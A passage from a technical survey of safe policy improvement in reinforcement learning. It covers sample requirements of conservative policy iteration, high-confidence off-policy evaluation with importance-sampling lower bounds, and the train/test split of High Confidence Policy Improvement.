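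A learned model of the advantages can serve as the chooser. It is good enough if its error, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is below $\varepsilon/2$, whereas the greedy update needs small errors in every state. A bad chooser makes the algorithm stop too early, but the improvement guarantee still holds because step 2 measures each proposal with actual runs.

The measurement is expensive. For each sample, the system draws a starting state from $\mu$, follows the current policy and stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. In the state where it stops, it picks one of the $n_a$ available actions at random, takes it and then follows the current policy to obtain a return $\hat{Q}$. The sample is

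$$x = n_a\,\hat{Q}\,\big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big),$$

which lies between $-n_aR$ and $n_aR$. Cutting the runs off after finitely many steps may bias the estimate by up to $\varepsilon/6$, so random error may use up only the other $\varepsilon/6$. For $k$ samples and an error $\Delta$ in either direction, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \mathbb{A}| > \Delta\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\Delta^2}{2n_a^2R^2}\right),$$

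where $\mathbb{A}$ here includes the small bias. Set $\Delta = \varepsilon/6$, and divide the error probability $\delta$ among all the updates that the algorithm might make. The number of samples per update must then be at least

$$k = \frac{72\,n_a^2R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta}\cdot\frac{72R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

With four actions, $R = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 1.45 million restarts for one update. The calculation uses 72 in the exponent, which follows from the inequality in the paper's main text. The appendix to a draft of the paper has 36 instead, which would halve the number of restarts. The algorithm may make up to 7,200 updates at these settings, for a total of about 10 billion restarts, and the chooser needs its own data as well.

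The number of restarts needed per update rises steeply when rewards are rare. On the advertising site, which has two actions, the better policy gains about 0.0006 clicks per visit. Even with a tolerance as large as that gain, each update would require about 18 billion restarts. Such large sample requirements explain why Thomas and colleagues saw no policy change within the range of their gridworld plots. They add that the analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to guarantee safety in practice. Kakade's thesis, for instance, gives one of the required sample sizes only up to an unspecified constant factor.

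Even when data is easy to collect, conservative policy iteration can need many iterations. In *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, Scherrer (2014) ran it on a problem with 100 states, and it took several million iterations to stop. Its guarantee about the final policy can be arbitrarily better than that of ordinary approximate policy iteration, which makes the full greedy update each time. However, its number of iterations grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the ordinary method. The final policy is also a mixture of every proposal, so the system must store them all.

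Scherrer then tried a line search, which tests larger and larger steps and keeps the best. On about 800 randomly generated problems, it always converged in fewer than 20 iterations and did better on average than full greedy updates. Kakade also recommends line searches, because real problems are seldom as bad as the worst case. In the two-state example, the rewards span 2, so $R = 2$ and the rule gives a step of 0.00125, but the best step is about 0.046. However, if the system must estimate each trial step's performance from data, a line search keeps the guarantee only if it accounts for the extra comparisons.

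### Which starting states improve

The distribution $\mu$ is a *restart distribution*, which means the algorithm must be able to start a run in a state drawn from it. This is easy in a simulator, but a hospital can't return a patient to last week's condition, and a website can't change a visitor's history.

Kakade and Langford want restarts because a system may otherwise never reach the states that matter. In one of their examples, the states form a line with the goal at one end. Two of the three actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With 50 states, random choices take about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until a run reaches it, no action looks better than another. If restarts cover the line evenly, some runs begin next to the goal, and the algorithm can learn what to do there first and then in states farther away.

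The guarantee then applies to performance from the restart states, and performance from the real starting states can fall. Suppose restarts are split evenly between mild and severe cases of a disease, but 95 per cent of real patients are mild cases. An update that gains 0.02 for severe cases and loses 0.01 for mild ones raises $\rho_\mu$ by 0.005, so the algorithm may accept it. For the real mix of patients, it lowers performance by 0.0085. Kakade and Langford say that, in general, not every update can improve both measures. They suggest giving the real starting states some weight in $\mu$, but prove nothing about the result.

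Someone who mainly wants to avoid a fall below the baseline can set $\mu$ to the real starting distribution. A restart is then simply a new run, and every update improves the performance that matters, with probability $1-\delta$ over the whole sequence. The price is that the algorithm may stop at a poor policy. When it stops, the remaining distance to an optimal policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_{\pi,\mu}(s)},$$

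where $d_{\pi^*}$ is the share of time that the optimal policy spends in each state when runs start from the real starting states. If the optimal policy relies on states that the current one almost never visits, the ratio is enormous. Even in the best case, where the ratio is 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ give a limit of 2, which is useless because performance is at most 1. To bring the limit down to 0.1, $\varepsilon$ must be 0.005, and the algorithm may then need up to 2.9 million updates.

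Using real starting states doesn't remove every risk, because each sample still includes one action chosen at random. On a website that action might be an odd advertisement, but in a hospital it would be a random treatment. Doctors would have to exclude the dangerous treatments, and the theorem doesn't account for such exclusions.

### Larger steps, weaker guarantees

Later researchers kept the idea of limited change and looked for larger steps. In 2013 Pirotta and colleagues replaced the worst-case constant with measures of how much the policy really changes. In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021), Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues tightened that result to

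$$\rho_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \rho_\mu(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{A}_{\text{new}}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{C\,S}{2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{A}_{\text{new}}$ is the policy advantage of the new policy itself. $C$ is the total change in action probabilities, averaged over the states the old policy visits. $S$ is the new policy's highest average advantage in any state minus its lowest. The penalty is small if the changes are confined to states the old policy rarely visits, or if the new policy's average advantage is similar in all states.

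In the two-state example, this bound gives a step of 0.028 and a guaranteed gain of 0.0139, compared with 0.0006 under Kakade and Langford's rule. One of the paper's three algorithms uses a single step size for all states, another chooses one for each state, and the most flexible chooses one for each action in each state. All three keep the step-by-step guarantee when the quantities in the bounds are known, and the paper analyses how much data the estimates need. But $S$ depends on the best and worst states, which are hard to find by sampling. The paper describes some terms of the tightest bound as typically unknown and uses a looser version for two of the algorithms.

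The best-known descendants of conservative policy iteration give up its guarantee for speed. Schulman and colleagues introduced *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) in 2015 and *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) in 2017. Both train one neural network to represent the policy and another to estimate values. TRPO limits the average difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities. PPO approximates this limit with a method called clipping, which takes less computation. Once an action's probability has moved by a set ratio, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

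Sandhu and Parr point out that TRPO's theoretical bound assumes error-free value estimates, which a neural network never produces. PPO's clipping is a heuristic with no theoretical bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Sandhu and Parr calculate that a guaranteed improvement requires the old and new policies' action probabilities to differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point in every state. They cite 2020 measurements by Engstrom and colleagues in which both TRPO and PPO took steps at least 20 times too large for the guarantee.

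So the success of PPO is evidence that limiting change helps training overall, but it is little evidence that any particular update improves the policy. This is usually acceptable in a simulator, where a bad update wastes some computing time and later updates can repair the policy. If a system treats patients while it learns, each update matters because a bad one can harm them.

Sandhu and Parr propose a different way out of the chicken-and-egg problem. They show that the loss from wrong value estimates depends only on errors in the states that the new policy visits. Their algorithm therefore keeps the official policy fixed while a second, exploratory policy moves gradually towards the intended one and collects data. Once the value estimates stop changing much, the algorithm makes the whole update at once. On Atari games and simulated robots, this matched or beat existing methods, with much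 larger updates. However, the safety risk comes earlier, because the exploratory policy acts in the world before anyone has shown that it performs well. The value estimates can also still be wrong after they stabilize.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz et al., 2026) notes that popular algorithms still handle value errors by restricting the update, and proposes making the restriction depend on how uncertain each estimate is. Its update multiplies an action's estimated advantage by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate's error and $\tau^2$ is how much true advantages typically vary. An estimate with $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$ is halved, and one with nine times that variance is multiplied by a tenth. Adding this update to existing algorithms improved their overall results in Go, chess and simulated control. The update is optimal only under a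 simplified model in which errors are unbiased and normally distributed, and it gives no bound on the chance of making the policy worse.

### A floor under the estimates

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover a guarantee for systems that only approximate the values. It argues that conservative policy iteration needs accurate values almost everywhere. This is a fair criticism of versions that calculate the policy advantage from an approximate value function. Kakade and Langford's original algorithm avoids the problem by measuring the advantage in fresh runs, but it needs many runs to do so.

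Their method, *Reliable Policy Iteration*, deliberately keeps its estimates low. Let $f_k(s,a)$ be the current estimate of the action values and $\mu_k$ the current policy (in this paper $\mu$ stands for a policy, not a distribution of starting states). Let $T_{\mu_k}f$ be the estimate after looking one step ahead: the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $f$ over what happens next. Among the functions that the system can represent, the method picks the new estimate $f$ that lies farthest from $f_k$ while satisfying

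$$T_{\mu_k} f \;\ge\; f \;\ge\; f_k$$

for every state and action. The right-hand inequality prevents any estimate from falling. The left-hand one requires each estimate to be no higher than one step of lookahead can support. Looking ahead again and again can then only raise the numbers, and they converge to the true action values, so $f$ must lie below the true values everywhere. A greedy update follows. The new policy chooses the actions that $f$ rates highest, so its own lookahead is at least as high as before, and $f$ is a valid lower bound for the new policy too.

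The estimates therefore form a floor that never falls, and every policy in the sequence performs at least as well as the floor. The policies can still get worse. Suppose the true value of the starting state is 0.60 under the current policy and the floor is 0.40. The next policy may have a true value of 0.45 and a floor of 0.42. The guarantee still holds because the floor has risen and the new policy is above it, even though performance has dropped by a quarter.

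A conservative version mixes the old and new policies, with a step size that maximises a lower bound on the gain. It measures this gain from the floor, because the old policy's true value is unknown. In the example, a gain of 0.05 over a floor of 0.40 guarantees a value of only 0.45, below the 0.60 that the user already has. Protection against falling below the baseline therefore depends on the first estimate $f_0$. If $f_0$ equals the baseline's true action values, no later policy can do worse than the baseline in any state, but the protection weakens as $f_0$ falls further below those values.

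In the paper's experiments, low estimates led to better policies than accurate ones did. One test was a stock-control problem with 50 stock levels and 50 possible orders, in which each method had to summarise 2,500 action values with 75 numbers. Conservative policy iteration and one of the *Safe Policy Iteration* algorithms estimated their own returns almost exactly, but Reliable Policy Iteration found better policies on average. A neural-network version of it was also competitive with or better than a standard algorithm on five simulated robots. On a walking task, its average return was 320 and the standard algorithm's was 200, though each method had only five training runs.

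The floor stops rising if the system cannot represent a higher estimate that satisfies both inequalities. Eshwar and colleagues defend this stalling as a consequence of preventing harmful updates.

The theorem also requires exact lookahead, which means knowing the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. It has no $\delta$, because it involves no sampling. The neural-network version has only sampled data, so it replaces the inequalities with a penalty for breaking them. Its estimates stayed below the measured returns most of the time, but it gives no limit on how often they might exceed them.

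## High-confidence off-policy evaluation: bounding a new policy's performance from old data

High-confidence off-policy evaluation computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance from trajectories recorded under the baseline, so it can test the policy without taking any new actions. Conservative policy iteration, by contrast, has to act to test a proposal, and it picks one action at random in each test run.

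### Reweighting the recorded runs

The baseline policy $\pi_b$ generated the recorded runs, so their proportions differ from those the new policy $\pi$ would produce. Importance sampling, a statistical technique that Precup and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2000, corrects for this difference. It multiplies each run's return by an *importance weight*, which is the run's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_b$.

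Both probabilities contain the same factors for the starting state, the rewards and the next states, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. These factors cancel, which leaves

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

The user therefore needs to know the probabilities with which the two policies choose actions, but doesn't need a model of the environment. The recorded state can omit something that matters, as long as both policies choose actions using only what the records contain.

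The *importance-weighted return* is $w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$. If the baseline can produce every run that the new policy can, its average over the baseline's runs is exactly the new policy's performance:

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)\, w(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi)\, G(\tau) = \rho(\pi).$$

Suppose every visitor to a website comes twice, always clicks class B ads and never clicks class A ads. On each visit, the baseline shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The new policy would show A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Each A multiplies the weight by 0.5, and each B multiplies it by 3.

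| Shown | Probability under baseline | Weight | Clicks | Weighted return | Probability × weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.16 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| B, A | 0.16 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| B, B | 0.04 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 0.72 |

The last column adds up to 1.2 clicks, which is what the new policy would earn (two visits at 0.6 each). The baseline earns 0.4. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its errors average out to zero over many sets of records, but the estimate from a single set can be far off. Here 60 per cent of the total comes from the 4 per cent of visitors who saw B twice. With records of 50 visitors, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them saw B twice, and the estimate then averages only 0.5.

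### Weights above a billion

The weights become extreme in longer runs. If the same site recorded 20 visits per visitor, a visitor who saw B every time would have a weight of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. The baseline would produce such a visitor about once in $10^{14}$ runs, so the site will never see one, but a bound that depends on the largest possible value has to allow for it.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, encountered this problem in a simplified version of Mountain Car, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps under a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a somewhat different one. They scaled returns to between 0 and 1. The largest ratio for a single step was close to 3, so over 20 steps the largest possible weighted return was above a billion. The largest observed was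 about 316, and the average was 0.191.

In a gridworld with runs of 100 steps, Thomas calculated a ceiling of about $9 \times 10^{59}$ on the weighted returns. The largest of 500,000 weighted returns was 68 and about 70 per cent were close to zero, yet their average matched the true performance of 0.900 to three decimal places. A small sample from such a distribution usually gives an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

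### Four lower bounds on the same data

Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the weighted returns, $\bar X$ their average, $\mu$ their true mean and $b$ the largest value they could take. The Chernoff–Hoeffding margin, used earlier for coin tosses, grows in proportion to $b$:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For the Mountain Car data with $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is $0.0039\,b$ and the lower bound is −5,831,000, which is useless because the scaled returns are never negative. (The paper gives $b$ as about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion, but its computed bounds correspond to about 1.5 billion.)

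The *empirical Bernstein* bound of Maurer and Pontil also uses the measured variance $V$ of the weighted returns:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound divides the ceiling $b$ by roughly the number of runs $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so the ceiling's effect shrinks faster as data accumulate. With a ceiling above a billion, 100,000 runs are still far too few, and the bound is −129,703.

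Anderson's bound avoids the ceiling. With these data, the observed share of runs below any given value is, with high probability, within 0.43 percentage points of the true share. The bound is the lowest average consistent with that limit, found by replacing the largest 0.43 per cent of the weighted returns with zero. This gives 0.055, so the 430 largest values supplied about 70 per cent of the original average. The bound also requires all the records to come from one old policy.

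Thomas and colleagues start from the empirical Bernstein bound and remove its dependence on $b$. They choose a threshold $c$ and replace every weighted return above it with $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Cutting off the upper tail can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of the $Y_i$ is also a lower bound on $\mu$. All the $Y_i$ lie between 0 and $c$, which gives

$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} ,$$

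where $V_Y$ is the measured variance of the $Y_i$. In the general theorem each trajectory can have its own threshold, and the records can come from several old policies.

A low threshold discards much of the value in the large weighted returns, and a high one increases the last term. For the Mountain Car data, the best threshold was around 100, which reduces the last term to about 0.009. The resulting lower bound was 0.154, not far below the sample average of 0.191.

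The threshold must not depend on the trajectories used to compute the bound. If a user tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the highest bound, that bound may be wrong more often than the stated error probability. Keeping the best-looking of many policies causes the same problem. Thomas and colleagues therefore use 1/20 of the trajectories to predict which threshold will work best, and compute the bound from the rest. They call this scheme ad hoc, and in his dissertation Thomas sets aside a fifth instead. Bottou and colleagues had independently proposed a similar method in 2013, but it takes the threshold from the same data as the bound and discards the runs with the largest weights, so its guarantee is only approximate. It also gave looser bounds in Thomas's gridworld tests.

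The 2015 bound is still in use. *Hi-CoLA*, the system for buses that can leave their fixed routes, uses it to label training examples for a neural network. The theorem covers the labels but not the network's errors in predicting them.

### Two million visitors to certify a small gain

Thomas and colleagues also tested the theorem on an advertising simulator trained on real data from a different large company than the earlier simulator. It described each visitor with 31 numbers and allowed up to 20 visits. The baseline earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and a new policy from a learning algorithm earned 0.086. After about 2 million trajectories, all from the baseline, the 95 per cent lower bound on the new policy's performance rose above 0.0765. That is roughly a week of traffic, since the site received several hundred thousand visitors a day. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound never rose above −22,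 even with ten times as much data.

With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound was 0.077, and Thomas and colleagues concede that such a small guaranteed gain may not justify switching policies. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. The theorem can also be used to calculate the confidence that the new policy meets a given standard. Thomas and colleagues plot this confidence for every possible standard, which shows how likely different losses and gains are to be ruled out. The user should still choose the standard and the error probability before looking at the plot.

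If clicks are roughly independent, a direct trial would need about 34,000 visitors to certify the same improvement using the empirical Bernstein bound, with returns between 0 and 20. Working from old records took about 60 times as many visitors, but it exposed none of them to an untested policy.

### Actions that the baseline never took

If the baseline never takes an action that the new policy takes, the records contain no evidence of what that action does. If the baseline had always shown A in the two-visit example, every recorded run would be A, A, with no clicks. The average weighted return would be 0, although the new policy would earn 1.2.

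The lower bound remains valid in such cases if returns are never negative. The weighted average includes only runs that the baseline can produce, so it omits the terms $\Pr(\tau \mid \pi)\,G(\tau)$ for all other runs, which can only make the average too low. The bound is therefore loose, and in the example it could never exceed zero.

This argument would fail if returns could be negative. If an untried drug could lead to a loss of 1,000 units, omitting the runs in which patients receive it would make the policy look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues prevent this by scaling returns so that the worst possible return is 0. An omitted run then counts as the worst possible outcome.

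*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods with high-probability guarantees, points out that evaluating a new policy requires data only on what that policy would do. Finding the best policy also requires data on what the best policy would do.

### Tighter bounds from the t-test and the bootstrap

The t-test and the bootstrap, the semi-safe methods introduced earlier, do not depend on the largest possible value. For the bootstrap, Thomas resamples the recorded trajectories 2,000 times, recalculates the estimate each time and uses a low percentile of the results, corrected for bias and skew, as the bound.

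Unlike the concentration bounds above, the bootstrap works with estimates that are not simple averages. One of these is *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

This weighted estimate always lies between the smallest and largest observed returns, so one huge weight can't push it above that range. In Thomas's gridworld, Mountain Car and advertising tests, bootstrapping an estimate of this kind gave the tightest bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* states that bootstrapped off-policy bounds are about ten times as data-efficient as bounds from concentration inequalities.

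The weighted estimate is biased when data are scarce. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, so the estimate is the return the baseline obtained. As trajectories accumulate, the estimate shifts towards the new policy's performance. Early bounds can therefore be too high if the new policy is worse than the baseline. In two gridworld tests of this kind, Thomas found error rates well above 5 per cent with few trajectories. He argues that this does little harm when the question is whether to replace the baseline, since the bounds seldom exceeded the baseline's performance. His argument fails if the user sets the standard below the baseline, because a policy worse than the standard could then pass.

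Weighted estimates also lose the protection against untried actions. Suppose the new policy produces outcomes of 0 and 1 equally often, while the baseline produces only 1. Ordinary importance sampling gives every record a weight of 0.5 and correctly estimates the new policy's mean as 0.5. The weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so it returns 1 however many records there are.

The scale of the returns matters for the bootstrap too. In Mountain Car, every step subtracts one point from the return, so every real run scores below zero. Most importance weights are close to zero, which pulls the ordinary importance sampling estimate towards zero and makes the policy look too good. *Bootstrapping with Models* reports that the bounds in preliminary tests were overconfident until the returns were rescaled to make zero the worst value. It recommends exact bounds when a strict guarantee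 is necessary and there is enough data.

### Why longer runs need so much more data

The average weight is always 1 when the baseline covers the new policy's actions, but the average squared weight can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With the advertising probabilities used above, each step multiplies it by

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.8} + \frac{0.6^2}{0.2} = 2 ,$$

so after $H$ steps it is $2^H$, or about a million for 20 steps. A smaller policy change has a much smaller effect. If the new policy showed A with probability 0.75, the factor per step would be about 1.016, and the average squared weight after 20 steps would be only 1.36. Small changes are therefore easier to evaluate from old records, as well as safer to make.

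Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$ even in a simple problem. At each step the system chooses between two actions. It earns 1 at the end if it chose the first action every time, and 0 otherwise. The old policy chooses uniformly at random, and the new one always chooses the first action. A recorded run earns 1 with probability $2^{-H}$, and its weight is then $2^H$, so the variance of the estimate from $n$ runs is $(2^H - 1)/n$.

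Weighted importance sampling does no better here. Its estimate is 0 until the first successful run appears and 1 afterwards. To have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one success, the user needs about 3 million runs for a 20-step task and about 3 billion for a 30-step task.

### Leaving factors out of the weight

A click on the third visit can't depend on advertisements shown on later visits. *Per-decision importance sampling* therefore weights each reward only by the actions up to that point:

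$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, w_t\, R_t , \qquad w_t = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_u \mid s_u)}{\pi_b(a_u \mid s_u)} .$$

This adds the assumption that the return is a sum of separate rewards. The estimate remains unbiased, and in Thomas's gridworld the largest single value fell from 68 to 1.6. But negative rewards can make the estimate hugely negative, which makes a lower bound too loose to be useful. Thomas therefore subtracts the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting, then adds the total back. The weighted sum again cannot fall below zero, but this loses much of the benefit in the gridworld, where most of the return arrives at the end. The largest value there rose to about 60.

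Thomas used this version, together with the cut-off theorem, on the later advertising simulator, where each trajectory had ten visits. With 100,000 trajectories, a tenth of them from a policy that chose at random, the lower bound was 0.00447 clicks per visit, above the baseline's 0.0043. Shorter trajectories probably explain much of the drop from 2 million trajectories to 100,000, although the policies and the company's data also differed.

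A user can also drop the factors for states that have no effect on the return, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) does. The user has to identify those states correctly, because dropping a state that does matter biases the estimate.

Guo and colleagues reduce the number of decisions in a run. They consider policies that choose among *options*, which are routines lasting several steps. A doctor who prescribes a week of treatment at once makes one choice instead of seven daily ones. If the new policy uses the same routines as the old one and each lasts at least $J$ steps, the worst-case growth of the variance over $H$ steps falls from $2^H$ to $2^{H/J}$. For 20 steps and five-step routines, the factor falls from about a million to 16. In a simulated taxi task, routines of two or three steps reduced the error by about a factor of ten. The old policy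 must already have chosen whole routines, and the records must show which ones, which is a demanding assumption.

### Models and doubly robust estimates

A different approach is to learn a model of the environment from the records and simulate the new policy in it. This avoids multiplying importance weights, so the estimate usually varies much less. It is also useful when the old policy's probabilities are unknown, as with doctors' past decisions, because importance sampling needs those probabilities to calculate its weights.

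The added assumption is that the model is right. *Bootstrapping with Models* distinguishes two ways it can be wrong. First, the records may lack data on an action, so its effect in the model has to be assumed. A pessimistic assumption keeps the lower bound below the true performance. In the Mountain Car model, for example, an untried action left the car where it was. Second, the method may be unable to represent the true environment. This error is more serious because more data will not remove it. In a test with cliffs to avoid, a model of the wrong form gave a lower bound that converged but was too loose. With an error in the other direction, the bound would have converged to a value above the true performance.

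*Doubly robust* estimates combine a model with importance weights. The model supplies an estimated value $\hat V$ for each state and $\hat Q$ for each action, and the weights apply only to its errors:

$$\hat V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, w_t \Big( R_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t) \Big) .$$

The bracket is the difference between what happened at step $t$ and what the model predicted. If the model is accurate, large weights multiply small numbers. If it is inaccurate, the weighted corrections still cancel its bias on average, provided the old policy's probabilities are correct and the model was not fitted to the trajectories it is used to correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes fitting the model on other parts of the data.

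Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine this correction with weighted importance sampling, then blend the result with a purely model-based estimate. This adds a little bias but lowers the variance, and often reduces the mean squared error by orders of magnitude. Their method produces an estimate, not a lower bound, and the cut-off theorem does not apply directly, because the weighted errors can be negative.

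*Bootstrapping with Models* uses the bootstrap to compute approximate bounds for the combined, doubly robust estimate. In Mountain Car, both this method and the purely model-based one gave tight bounds with less data than importance sampling alone. In the cliff test, an incorrect model made the doubly robust bound looser than the one from weighted per-decision importance sampling alone until more trajectories were available.

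A model-based bootstrap can fall well short of its stated confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a model for problems with finitely many states and actions, generate new sets of trajectories from it and measure how much the estimate of the new policy's value varies across them. The method can use fragments of trajectories, which ordinary bootstrapping cannot. Its theory assumes the Markov property and data on every state and action that the new policy uses, and holds only in the limit of large samples. In a cliff-walking task with 50 trajectories from another policy, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in only 72 of 100 repetitions, though they were too wide for anyone to rely on. The result with 200 trajectories is more worrying, because the intervals looked precise but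 contained the true value only 88 times. Resampling whole recorded trajectories gave intervals of the same width that contained it 94 times.

Training several models and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty is even riskier. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) reports that a naive version of this method gave poor confidence intervals.

### Bounds that avoid multiplying the ratios

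If the recorded state has the Markov property, the route by which a run reached it no longer matters. The user can then compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, instead of comparing whole runs. For the simplest model-based estimate, Wang and colleagues give the variance with many trajectories as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\!\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)}\right)^{2} \operatorname{Var}\big(r + V_\pi(s') \mid s,a\big)\right],$$

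where $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, and $s'$ is the next state. The steps add up instead of multiplying. If a visitor's state doesn't depend on which advertisements came before, the ratio in the example above is never more than 3, even after 20 visits. In the two-action problem of Guo and colleagues the ratio still reaches $2^H$, because the only route to the reward is one that the old policy almost never takes.

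*CoinDICE* (2020) estimates corrections of this kind and obtains upper and lower bounds by solving an optimisation problem. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) instead considers all the action-value functions that fit the data well enough and uses the lowest performance among them as the lower bound. To make this computable, it restricts the search to a class of smooth functions. If the true function lies outside the class, the lower bound may be too high.

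Problems with a single decision per run have no product of ratios and allow stronger results. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound for the weighted estimate without relying on the bootstrap, and report tighter intervals than its main competitors. The economics survey describes a 2024 method that smooths large weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off. The method's bounds also hold when the user selects among several policies, a case the 2015 theorem does not cover by itself.

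*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives intervals for individual outcomes that are valid with any amount of data. It discards records at random until the rest resemble what the new policy would have produced, which makes the intervals more conservative. With the advertising probabilities above, this procedure would keep about a third of the records for one decision, but only about one in 3.5 billion for runs of 20 decisions. *PERRY* (2025) instead adds synthetic data to the real records and gives two methods for computing intervals from the combination.

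Most of these methods need many separate runs, but some users have only a few very long ones, such as months of measurements from a handful of patients. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an error bound for such data. As the runs get longer, both the error and the probability that the bound fails shrink to zero, even if the number of runs is fixed. The proof assumes that the value of an action is a sum of separate effects, one for each measurement, and that only a few measurements matter. A model built on this assumption would miss the danger of a treatment that harms only elderly patients with weak kidneys.

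## Choosing a candidate and testing it on fresh data

A learning algorithm can't just adopt the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, because the $1-\delta$ confidence level applies to each bound individually, not to the highest of several. When Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments, the error rates were much too high. He compares it to forming a hypothesis from an experiment's data and then testing it on the same data.

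### How two tests can double the error

Suppose the search covers two policies, both below the standard. Each test passes its policy by mistake with probability up to $\delta$, and the algorithm errs if either test does, so its error probability can reach $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is 10 per cent if the two mistakes never occur on the same data, and 9.75 per cent if they are independent. For $k$ bad policies the upper bound is $k\delta$. If the tests are independent, the error rate can reach $1-(1-\delta)^k$, which is 64 per cent for 20 policies and 99.4 per cent for 100. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. Similar policies tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the rate, but a real search may try thousands of policies and favours those that happen to look good on the data.

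A standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which limits each of $k$ tests to an error probability of $\delta/k$ so that the total stays within $\delta$. This widens the margin. If the average is normally distributed and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.64 standard errors for one test, 2.33 for five and 3.29 for a hundred. Keeping the original margin therefore takes twice as much data for five tests and four times as much for a hundred. The correction can't be applied directly to a search over all possible action probabilities, because that search covers infinitely many policies.

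Thomas also argues that policy improvement doesn't require many tests, because someone who wants to improve a policy needs only one policy that passes. Drug researchers, by contrast, may have to test many hypotheses to find out which symptoms a drug relieves.

### One candidate, one test

High Confidence Policy Improvement, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, keeps the search and the test apart:

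1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy $\pi_c$.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $L(\pi_c)$ from the test set, using the exact bound, the t-test or the bootstrap.
4. Return $\pi_c$ if $L(\pi_c) \ge \rho_-$. Otherwise return *No Solution Found*.

The proof is short. Once the training set is given, the candidate is one fixed policy, and the test trajectories are independent of how the algorithm chose it. Whatever the training set contains, a bad candidate passes with probability at most $\delta$. Averaging over all possible training sets gives

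$$\Pr(\text{bad policy returned}) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\rho(\pi_c) < \rho_-\}\,\Pr\big(L(\pi_c) \ge \rho_- \mid D_{\text{train}}\big)\Big] \le \delta ,$$

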